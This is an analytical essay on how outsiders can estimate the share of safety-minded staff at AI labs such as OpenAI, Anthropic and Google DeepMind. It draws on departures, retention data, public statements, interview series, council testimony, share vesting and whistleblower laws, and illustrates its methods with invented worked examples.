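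People who leave without giving a reason need their own category because they are often the largest group. In a hypothetical group of 14 leavers, five cite safety, three cite something else and six give no reason. The share who left over safety is then between 36% and 79%, depending on how many of those six did.

The outsider needs to compare departures with normal turnover for the same kind of job. SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm, puts turnover at twelve large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff. If that is an annual rate, a safety team of 30 engineers would lose two or three people in an ordinary year. It would lose five or more about one year in eight by chance alone, so five departures in a year do not show that people are leaving at an unusual rate.

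Where people go after leaving also matters. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, OpenAI's alignment lead, and John Schulman, a co-founder, had moved to Anthropic that year, and that chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had started his own company. OpenAI lost three safety-minded people, but all three stayed in the industry, and two of them raised the share of safety-minded staff at Anthropic. Leaving for a charity at a fraction of the pay is stronger evidence of concern about safety than joining a rival for a raise.

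### Retention and movement between labs

The most widely quoted figures on staff turnover at labs are the two-year retention rates in SignalFire (2025), including the 80% figure for Anthropic. The last column gives the equivalent constant annual loss rate, which is one minus the square root of the two-year retention rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
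| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and which rarely show whether someone resigned or lost their job. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire also has an interest in publicising its data, because it invests in AI start-ups and uses the same data to help them recruit. However, none of the investments it highlights is a frontier lab.

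Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that the start-up labs' small size and short history make retention hard to assess. Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined by early 2023, and most of its current staff have been there for less than two years.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely in the case of DeepMind. Factors other than a preference for caution may explain part of these ratios. If they compare raw numbers of people, they partly reflect company size. OpenAI had about 1,700 staff in late 2024 and Anthropic about 940, so a raw ratio of eight would be about 4.4 per employee. Anthropic was also growing quickly and had more vacancies for its size, and SignalFire attributes some of the movement to its being "the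 hot new startup". Fortune (2025) reports that rivals tried to keep researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete clauses. Such clauses are generally void in California but can be enforceable in London, so they may delay moves from DeepMind more than moves from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's long-term safety staff in 2024

The best-known estimate of safety departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 were left by August 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest.

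Losing 14 of 30 people is far above OpenAI's usual turnover of 18% a year. At that rate, about four people would have left if the departures took eight months.

Most of the 14 departures can be matched to names. Goldman lists ten people, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed for leaking, makes 13. The starting figure of 30 is harder to verify because it depends on whom Kokotajlo counted as working on AGI safety. He had also been gone for four months by August, although he still had friends there. The quoted part of OpenAI's reply to Goldman defended its safety record but didn't address the numbers.

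The reasons people left are less certain than the number who left. Kokotajlo, a committed critic of OpenAI, said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that many shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Research groups also break up for other reasons. By mid-2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's AI model, still worked at Meta, according to TechRepublic. That group lost about 5% of its members a month over two and a half years, compared with about 8% a month in Kokotajlo's group. Talented researchers with offers from rivals are hard to keep, and OpenAI had also just closed the team that many in Kokotajlo's group worked in.

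Other writers have stretched Kokotajlo's figure. Goldman's headline was "nearly half of AGI safety staffers". Two months later, Fortune referred to around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", a larger group that would include people working on the safety of existing products. Obsolete's *End of an Era* changed "nearly half" to "more than half". An outsider should use the original claim, which concerned about 14 people.

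The 14 who left were less than 2% of the company. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete. The 30 AGI safety researchers Kokotajlo counted were 3.9% of staff at the start, and the remaining 16 were 0.9% at the end. If all 30 had stayed, OpenAI's growth would still have cut their share to 1.8%, and the departures roughly halved it again. This assumes that OpenAI hired no new AGI safety researchers in the meantime, so the real fall may have been smaller.

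### Closed and merged teams

In May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. That October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he had led, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for such systems. In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its small Mission Alignment team and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

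OpenAI next reorganised in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. It put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added the denial and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on much of the substance. Senior staff in separate areas, such as biological risks and cybersecurity, now handle the work, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The dispute is over whether that arrangement still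 counts as a team. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relied on the same Financial Times report, so his article isn't independent confirmation.

Closing a team shows what managers want, but it changes the mix of views among staff only if people leave as a result. Constantin found that nobody appears to have lost a job over the Preparedness changes. Kokotajlo said that some former superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. An outsider who subtracts everyone on a closed team from the number of safety-minded staff will therefore often undercount them.

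Commercial executives were leaving OpenAI at the same time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam and the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, among recent departures, along with the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. The head of the applications business had moved to a part-time advisory role. The full list is more consistent with high turnover among senior staff in general than with the loss of cautious staff that the safety departures alone would suggest.

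### Public resignations in 2026

Several people left AI labs in the second week of February 2026, and press coverage often grouped them together. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he might study poetry. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay, where she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI, also left that week, but neither gave safety concerns as a reason.

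A careful coder would probably put Sharma under both safety and personal reasons. Hitzig objected to a commercial decision because she worried that advertising would lead OpenAI to exploit what users had confided to its chatbot. Whether she counts as a safety leaver depends on how broadly the coder defines serious harm. Wu and Ba don't count as safety leavers. So of the four people who left that week, only Sharma and possibly Hitzig left over safety, and they worked at different companies.

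Coxon's resignation in September is easier to classify, because he said he left over safety. It was also costly, because Anthropic was planning to list its shares within weeks, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. That cost makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him. Two of them publicly backed some of his claims.

If Anthropic were still losing 11% of its staff a year, about ten people would have left in an average week that September. Nine of them would have attracted no attention, and their reasons would matter as much to an estimate as Coxon's.

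### What keeps people quiet or in their jobs

Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee's silence was very weak evidence of what they thought of the company. That month the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company began releasing former staff from the agreements.

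Coded reasons for departures before that date will therefore undercount people who left over safety. If an outsider finds that 5% of OpenAI's leavers criticised it in 2023 and 15% did in late 2024 (both invented figures), the change in the rules could explain the whole increase. Some leavers may still keep quiet because of ordinary duties of confidentiality, or because they want a reference or expect to work with former colleagues again.

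Shares also affect when people leave. Employees usually earn them gradually, which is called *vesting*, and lose any unvested shares when they go. Stock accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The listing was due to trigger a charge of $8.2 billion for restricted stock, with another $24.1 billion spread over about two years, according to the French report *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. If the later charge covers stock that staff still have to earn, it averages about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Amounts vary widely between early and recent hires, but the unvested stock would give many people who dislike the company's direction a strong reason to wait before leaving.

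Until a company goes public, its staff can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, with a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A worried employee with 20 months' service had a reason to stay another four months in case Anthropic repeated the offer. OpenAI completed a buyback of nearly $7 billion in 2026, ETV Bharat reported.

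Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on 19 November 2026. Companies that go public usually bar insiders from selling for three to six months, a period called a *lock-up*. Anthropic instead let employees sell 10% of their shares on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees will have to set the number of shares, price and date of their sales in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before the first sale.

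According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the prospectus has a longer list of release dates for different groups of shareholders, which runs until after the results for the second quarter of 2027. The early releases cover both current and former employees. Someone who resigns can therefore still sell vested shares, so unvested stock is the main thing that ties staff to Anthropic.

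Money from share sales can also make it easier to leave. About 2,800 of Anthropic's employees held shares worth more than $10 million at the offer price, according to Hill.com's figures in Tiền Phong. Once they can sell, they can afford to resign on principle, retire or start a company, so departures may well rise in 2027 even if nobody's views change. An outsider should mark vesting and sale dates on the timeline before attributing a wave of resignations to any event at the company, and should be equally cautious about treating low turnover in late 2026 as a sign that employees are content.

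### Why hiring can matter more than resignations

A hypothetical lab has 100 staff, 30 of them safety-minded. In one year, 20% of the safety-minded staff leave, compared with 10% of the others. The lab then hires until it has 200 people, and 10% of the new hires are safety-minded.

| | Safety-minded | Others | Total | Safety-minded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
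| Leavers | 6 | 7 | 13 | 46% |
| Those who stay | 24 | 63 | 87 | 28% |
| New hires | 11 | 102 | 113 | 10% |
| After hiring | 35 | 165 | 200 | 18% |

Safety-minded staff leave at twice the rate of their colleagues and make up nearly half of the leavers. But their departures reduce the safety-minded share by only two percentage points, from 30% to 28%, while hiring reduces it by another ten, to 18%. An outsider reading the farewell posts might wrongly conclude that resignations were removing most of the lab's cautious people. Without hiring, resignations at these rates would take almost six years to bring the share down to 18%. To get back to 30%, the lab would have needed about 32% of its new hires to be safety-minded.

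Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them, according to SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so the balance of views there now depends mostly on those recent hires.

Labs can hire people for their outlook, and Anthropic appears to try to. Its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to an Axios report relayed by Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. An anonymous candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered that they wouldn't be happy, though nobody has verified the account. Amodei has reportedly worried that large sums of money will make it harder to retain people who believe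 in the mission.

An interview question about safety filters weakly once candidates know the preferred answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of applicants are safety-minded and 90% of them pass the interview, while 60% of the others pass because they have rehearsed. The safety-minded share of those who pass is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%, only slightly above the 20% among applicants. Who applies probably matters more. People who think a lab is reckless tend not to apply there, and people who think all frontier labs are reckless don't apply to any of them.

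Some evidence from outside AI suggests that this kind of sorting is powerful. Research published by the Cato Institute found that executives who shared a political party were 34% more likely to work at the same firm. This sorting explained 61% of the increase in partisanship among executives, and most of the sorting came from where people lived. AI labs cluster in San Francisco and London, so location may shape their staff's views without any recruiter intending it.

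Growth also changes the mix of jobs. The technical share of Anthropic's staff fell from 61% to 56% in about a year because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which drew on a report by the company. The effect on opinion is probably small. At the invented lab where 35% of researchers and 8% of other staff would say yes to "stop alone", the same change would lower the company-wide share from 24.5% to 23.1%.

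Junior people's share of Anthropic's technical hires also fell, from 27% to 9%. If Samuel Marks is right that concern about AI rises with seniority at Anthropic, this might push the balance towards caution. But a senior engineer hired after fifteen years at a payments company may be no more worried about AI than a new graduate.

### From leavers to those who remain

An outsider who knows what share of leavers are safety-minded can work back to their share of staff before the departures, but only by assuming how much faster or slower they leave. If *L* is the safety-minded share of leavers and *k* is their leaving rate divided by everyone else's, the share of staff is:

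*p* = *L* / (*L* + *k* × (1 − *L*))

In the invented lab, *L* is 46% and *k* is 2, which gives the correct answer of 30%. An outsider who wrongly assumed that everyone leaves at the same rate would estimate 46%. The estimate would be 18% if *k* were 4, and 63% if *k* were 0.5, meaning that safety-minded people tend to stay and argue, as the liberals in private equity did. Nobody has measured *k* at an AI lab, so the make-up of the leavers supports a wide range of estimates.

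People draw opposite conclusions from a single resignation. Some see it as a sign that many colleagues quietly share the same worries. Others argue that the worried people are the ones who leave, so the staff who remain must be comfortable with their work.

An invented example shows how strongly a resignation can support the first reading. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and each safety-minded employee has a 1 in 500 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation that year is about 45% if 300 employees are safety-minded and about 10% if only 50 are. Seeing at least one is therefore substantial evidence of widespread concern, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5.

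That ratio shrinks if isolation drives people out. An employee with 300 sympathetic colleagues may think it worth staying to argue, while one with 50 may give up. If members of the smaller group resign publicly at three times the rate, the chance of seeing at least one resignation rises from 10% to 26%, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

The second reading, that departures have reduced the safety-minded share of staff, holds only if many people leave. One resignation from a lab with 300 safety-minded staff leaves 299, which barely changes their share. The argument is much stronger for Kokotajlo's small group, because nearly half of it left within months. The reading could be true of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers in 2024 and false of the company as a whole.

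When safety staff mostly stop leaving a lab, the lab may have reassured its cautious employees, or it may have few of them left. To tell which, an outsider can list everyone who worked on long-term safety there on a fixed date, for example by using the names on its safety papers from one year, and check how many are still at the lab and still doing that work. If most have stayed, it is more likely that the lab reassured them. If most have gone, the outsider then needs to find out whether the lab replaced them.

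## What current and former staff say in public

Some former staff explain publicly why they left a lab, and some current staff post on social media, give interviews or argue on forums. These statements contain more information than a signature because the speakers choose their own words and add their own conditions. But they are easy to cherry-pick, and someone who collects quotations until a pattern appears will usually find the one they expected. Researchers can avoid this by deciding whose statements to read, and how to classify them, before reading any.

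### From statements to data

The outsider should start with a list of people rather than quotations. They could draw 400 names at random from the kind of staff list a survey would use, then search the same sources for each person's public statements from the same six months. Former staff should be listed separately.

The next step is *coding*, or assigning each statement to a category under written rules. Each statement can be coded "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not addressed" on the questions "stop alone", "stop together" and "launch on time". The table shows a trial of this coding on statements reported by SMARTmania, The Daily Wire and KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), plus one from an online forum.

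| Speaker | Statement | Stop alone | Stop together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction is about as likely as a coin toss, and companies could stop unilaterally | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | The chance of extinction is at least 10%, but his work reduces it | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Julie Steele and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | AI development should slow down immediately | Unclear | Unclear |
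| An OpenAI employee on a forum | Dangerous superintelligence is probably the top threat to humanity, but a pause would be a mistake | No | No |
| Morgan Dwyer, representing OpenAI | Nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it | Unclear | Unclear |

The forum employee shows why coders have to read the whole statement. He thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades, and he felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work. He argued that a pause would deprive people of the benefits of AI, and that computing power would build up and cause a sudden leap once the pause ended. But he also said he would happily support an advance ban on dangerous kinds of superintelligence, and a coder who read only that part might count him as a yes.

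None of the five statements addresses the "launch on time" question, which tests for a commercial outlook. Staff have little reason to announce that a product should ship on schedule, so public statements are a poor way to estimate the share of staff who are commercially minded. A shortage of commercial opinions online doesn't mean that few people hold them.

As with reasons for leaving, two people should code every statement separately. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because coders who mark nearly everything "not addressed" will agree most of the time by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

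*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of statements the coders agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder used each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 statements into "yes" and "anything else". Both choose yes for 20 and both choose something else for 65, so they agree on 85%. Only the first coder chooses yes for another 10, and only the second for the remaining 5. The first therefore says yes 30% of the time and the second 25%, so they would agree 60% of the time by chance (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75). Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 0.63. Anything above 0.6 is commonly called "substantial" agreement, though the cut-off is arbitrary.

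Kappa is most useful when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 statements. Both say yes to the same 2, each says yes to another 2 alone, and both say no to the other 94. Their raw agreement is 96%, but kappa is only 0.48, and they agree on just 2 of the 6 statements that either of them marked yes. This usually means the coding rules are vague. The coders should rewrite the rules and try a new batch of statements, then report the kappa they reached before discussing their disagreements.

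### Counting the people who said nothing

Most people on the list will have made no public statement. Even among the 1,134 people willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on the subject, only 70 (6%) added a comment.

Suppose the outsider's 400 names come from the invented lab where 35% of staff would say yes to "stop together". The outsider finds 20 people who said yes in public, 4 who said no and 376 who said nothing clear. Of the 24 who stated a view, 83% said yes. Depending on what the other 376 think, the share of all 400 who would say yes could be anywhere from 5% to 99%.

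The 83% is far above the true 35% because people who would stop were about nine times as likely to speak up. At this lab, 140 of the 400 would stop, and 20 of them (14%) said so. Only 4 of the other 260 (1.5%) spoke.

An outsider who can guess that ratio, *k*, can correct for it with the same formula as for leavers, taking *L* as the share of speakers who said yes. The estimated share of staff who want to stop stays at 83% if *k* is 1, and falls to 63% if *k* is 3, 36% if it is 9, and 20% if it is 20.

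A high *k* is plausible because talking about danger is part of a safety researcher's job. The Daily Wire's account of the days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 names OpenAI safety researchers Steele and Wang, and Anna Wang, who works on safety at Anthropic. A payments engineer with the same worries may never have posted about them. An outsider should therefore estimate *k* separately for safety teams, other researchers and everyone else.

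The speakers also influence one another. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits Coxon with starting a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they already held once they see others do it. If so, ten posts in the week after Coxon resigned are weaker evidence than ten posts spread over a quiet year.

### The frominside.ai interviews

In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research put on a website called frominside.ai 12 of its filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several of the participants talk openly about human extinction, and Nanda called his own figure of 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

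Palisade approached people it already knew, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. It had filmed 22 interviews and published 12 when SMARTmania wrote about the project. Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it already had a view when it chose whom to approach. It has been open about the sample's limits.

Each stage of selection multiplies the effect of the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who would stop are twice as likely as others to know someone at Palisade, three times as likely to accept an invitation and one and a half times as likely to appear in the first batch. The product, *k*, is then 9, and if 35% of a lab's staff would stop, so would 83% of those in the first batch of interviews.

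The only one of the 12 from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, no longer works there. He has also led Palisade itself, so the series contains no independent evidence about Anthropic's current staff. Two other participants, Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, had signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024, so the letter and the interviews aren't entirely separate evidence.

One position is easier to understand from the interviews than from surveys. Nanda was asked why he stays at a company whose product he thinks might kill everyone. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that the companies wouldn't stop building these systems because he left, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. His answer is a reason not to treat continued employment as a sign of comfort. But what he said is consistent with either yes or no on "stop alone".

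### Testimony in New York

Lawmakers sometimes ask lab staff to speak on the record. In September 2024, former OpenAI employee William Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned a larger group. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* called the session a rare hearing of the full council.

Recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Coxon said the companies worked like start-ups that break things and fix them later. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Staff representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety.

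Neither panel represents the staff. One consists of people who disliked the labs enough to leave, and the other of people sent by their employers. KSAT reported no rank-and-file employees speaking for themselves at the hearing, although such employees make up nearly all of the group an outsider wants to know about. Averaging the two panels' views would therefore not give an estimate of staff opinion.

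The questioning also shows how hard it is to get a codable answer. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company representative to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called the reply "flippant at best". Dwyer's answer gives no probability to record, but it does contain a strict-sounding rule about which models not to train. An outsider could ask which model OpenAI has declined to train under that rule, and who decides when the case for control is strong enough.

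### What a statement costs the speaker

Coders should record whether each statement agreed with the employer's public position that day. As with signatures, a statement that contradicts the employer's position is better evidence of the speaker's own view than one that repeats it.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must pace the development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman agreed. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who called for a slowdown in August did so before the chief executive had, but by October the same call meant agreeing with him. An outsider should code posts from the two periods separately, because a rise in calls for a slowdown after 12 September could come entirely from people who now felt safe making them or thought it would please their boss.

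How much a speaker risks by stating a view also depends on the audience. The OpenAI employee who opposed a pause took a position that suited his company's interests, but he wrote on a forum where many readers think a pause is essential.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, gave up his job in autumn 2026, saying that the companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". According to thezvi, Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction, and his complaint is about everyday carelessness. An outsider who coded only beliefs about catastrophe would miss him, although he fits the working definition of safety-minded.

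#### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that labs warn about AI to attract customers and investors, since a product that might destroy the world sounds very powerful. Executives may also gain from a joint slowdown, since it would hold their rivals back while they were ahead. According to SMARTmania, Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. If he is right, promising to slow down if the others do commits a lab to little.

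Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind partly accepts the suspicion. She told Palisade that viewers should absolutely distrust what she said, because the lab pays her. Punto Informatico calls this the most honest reply on the site, but notes that it doesn't settle the question. A reasonable test is to look at people the lab no longer pays. Coxon left shortly before a stock market listing, and Robinson accused OpenAI of a poor safety culture. Neither makes sense as advertising, because carelessness doesn't attract software customers. The marketing theory explains what executives say much better than it explains what staff who quit say and do.

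thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who asked what Anthropic really stands for. Amodei answered with a list of things the company had done, including backing California's AI safety law, delaying the Mythos model, clashing with the US defence department, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

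Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each item on his list. thezvi accepts that the decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may pay for some precautions and refuse others. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin adds a case where Anthropic's public message and private lobbying seem to conflict. Anthropic asks for regulation, but it circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a court, and each order would expire after 45 days.

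This evidence is mostly about executives. It helps in estimating staff views mainly because it shows what employees can say without contradicting management. Wiblin also argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will conclude they are working for "the bad guys". If executives do adjust their public position to keep worried employees, their calls for caution are weak evidence that the company has a number of such employees.

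### Insiders' guesses about their colleagues

Some current and former employees estimate what their colleagues think, as well as giving their own opinions. These estimates are best recorded separately from the speaker's own views, along with the speaker's team, the date, the group the estimate covers and the basis for it.

In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a forum post to correct misconceptions about the company. He counted about 100 researchers working on capabilities (making models more able), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He also wrote that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, though more had joined to reduce risks of some kind. He made clear that his claim about employees' motives was an impression, not a survey result.

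Hilton's first claim, that about 21% of researchers worked on alignment, is a count of jobs that colleagues could check. His second is about motives, which he couldn't observe directly. Both describe OpenAI when it was much smaller. He said researchers were around half of the organisation, which implies a staff of about 290. The press figure of 4,500 is at least fifteen times that.

Hilton also noted in the post that four of the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment team in late 2020 were still there, and that none had joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded around that time. A critic replied that this was literally true but misleading, because it covered only the alignment team, and many of the safety-minded people who left had been engineers on other teams.

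Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who called for a coordinated slowdown in his comment on the July 2026 letter, has given a bleaker picture in forum discussions. He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that employees who care a great deal often become stressed and leave, usually because they feel sidelined and very rarely because the company fires them. He thought most of the remaining staff had no strong beliefs about where their work was heading, which he considered normal. Another commenter took this to mean that most lab employees don't take their own leaders' warnings seriously, and called that insane.

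Gao is worried himself, so the false consensus effect should have raised his guess. He still guessed low, which makes the guess more believable. But worried colleagues may keep quiet around him too, and he may set a high bar for what counts as a strong belief.

One reply gave a different explanation for the same indifference. If cautious people avoid applying and cautious employees feel sidelined until they leave, OpenAI has filtered them out, whether or not anyone intended it. An outsider can estimate the current share of safety-minded staff without choosing between the two explanations. The choice matters for a forecast, because ordinary indifference could fade after an alarming incident, while people who have left would have to be hired back.

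#### Friends, teams and offices

Nobody at a company of thousands knows a representative sample of its staff. In the invented lab, 70% of the 1,000 researchers and 23% of the 3,000 other staff would say yes to "stop together". A researcher who bases her guess on 40 colleagues, 34 of them researchers, will estimate 63%, even if she knows each person's view. A salesman who knows 40 colleagues, only four of them researchers, will estimate 28%. The true figure is 35%, so both estimates are wrong even though both people reported honestly on the colleagues they know.

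The problem gets worse when departments contain separate circles. Gao wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled every year he had been there, and that people from Google or Amazon tended to cluster together and keep their old company's habits. Staff are also split between offices, so a DeepMind researcher in London may have little idea what colleagues in California say over lunch.

It helps to ask for a separate guess about each department. If the researcher guesses 70% for the 1,000 people in research and 25% for the 3,000 people elsewhere, the average weighted by headcount is (70 × 1,000 + 25 × 3,000) / 4,000, or about 36%. She should also say how many people outside her department she has talked to about this, since a guess based on two conversations deserves little weight.

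Outsiders with good access make similar guesses. The writer Jasmine Sun described a researcher who was less worried about what AI would do to people than about people remaining in charge. She added that she didn't think this belief was common in the labs, according to Qureshi. That caveat matters because listeners will remember the strange opinion and may assume it is widespread. The blogger thezvi finds that Anthropic's technical staff understand the dangers better than people at other labs, but he has also met Anthropic employees who think competence alone will be enough. People who seek out a blogger on AI risk are probably more interested in safety than their colleagues.

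### Rules on what staff can say

Confidentiality agreements affect what staff say in public as well as how often they say it. An employee can usually say that she is worried, but may not be free to describe the failed test that worried her. Her post will then be vaguer than her reasons, and a researcher classifying posts may mark it "unclear".

Companies also commonly require approval for interviews. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, invited researchers from several labs and other organisations to hold discussions that it would publish. Most of them were interested, but many later said that their organisations wouldn't approve of them sharing their positions publicly. An outsider who saw only the published discussions couldn't have distinguished those people from others who weren't interested.

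Others stay silent to protect their influence. In 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described lab staff who shared concerns privately with the consultancy Gladstone AI because they feared they would lose their say in later decisions if they went public. Non-disparagement agreements have also silenced some former staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders who want to report a danger, has surveyed employees at frontier labs about what stops them from speaking up, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

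Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures from retaliation. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Law | Status | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues able to investigate |
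| EU AI Act | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the Act | Their employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in Congress in May 2025; apparently not passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failure to deal with a serious danger to the public | Their employer, regulators or Congress |

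SB 53's special protection covers only a narrow group of employees. It excludes a recruiter or salesman who learns of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An older California law, however, covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The law's future is uncertain because the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would, according to Wiblin, override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

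The EU rules go further and can protect someone who speaks to the press or posts publicly. The person must normally have reported the breach to the authorities first and received no adequate response, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. DeepMind's London staff rely on separate British law.

None of these laws protects an employee merely for posting that the company is moving too fast. They cover reports of dangers and violations, while most of the statements an outsider wants to classify are opinions. Better protection may even reduce public statements, if people who would have gone to the press take their evidence to a regulator confidentially instead.

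Whistleblower rewards could also keep staff from speaking in public, because people hoping for one have good reason to stay quiet while their case is open, and a case can take years. The US securities regulator already pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, and an employee who thought a lab had misled investors about safety could apply. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

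## Donations, research papers and job adverts as indirect measures

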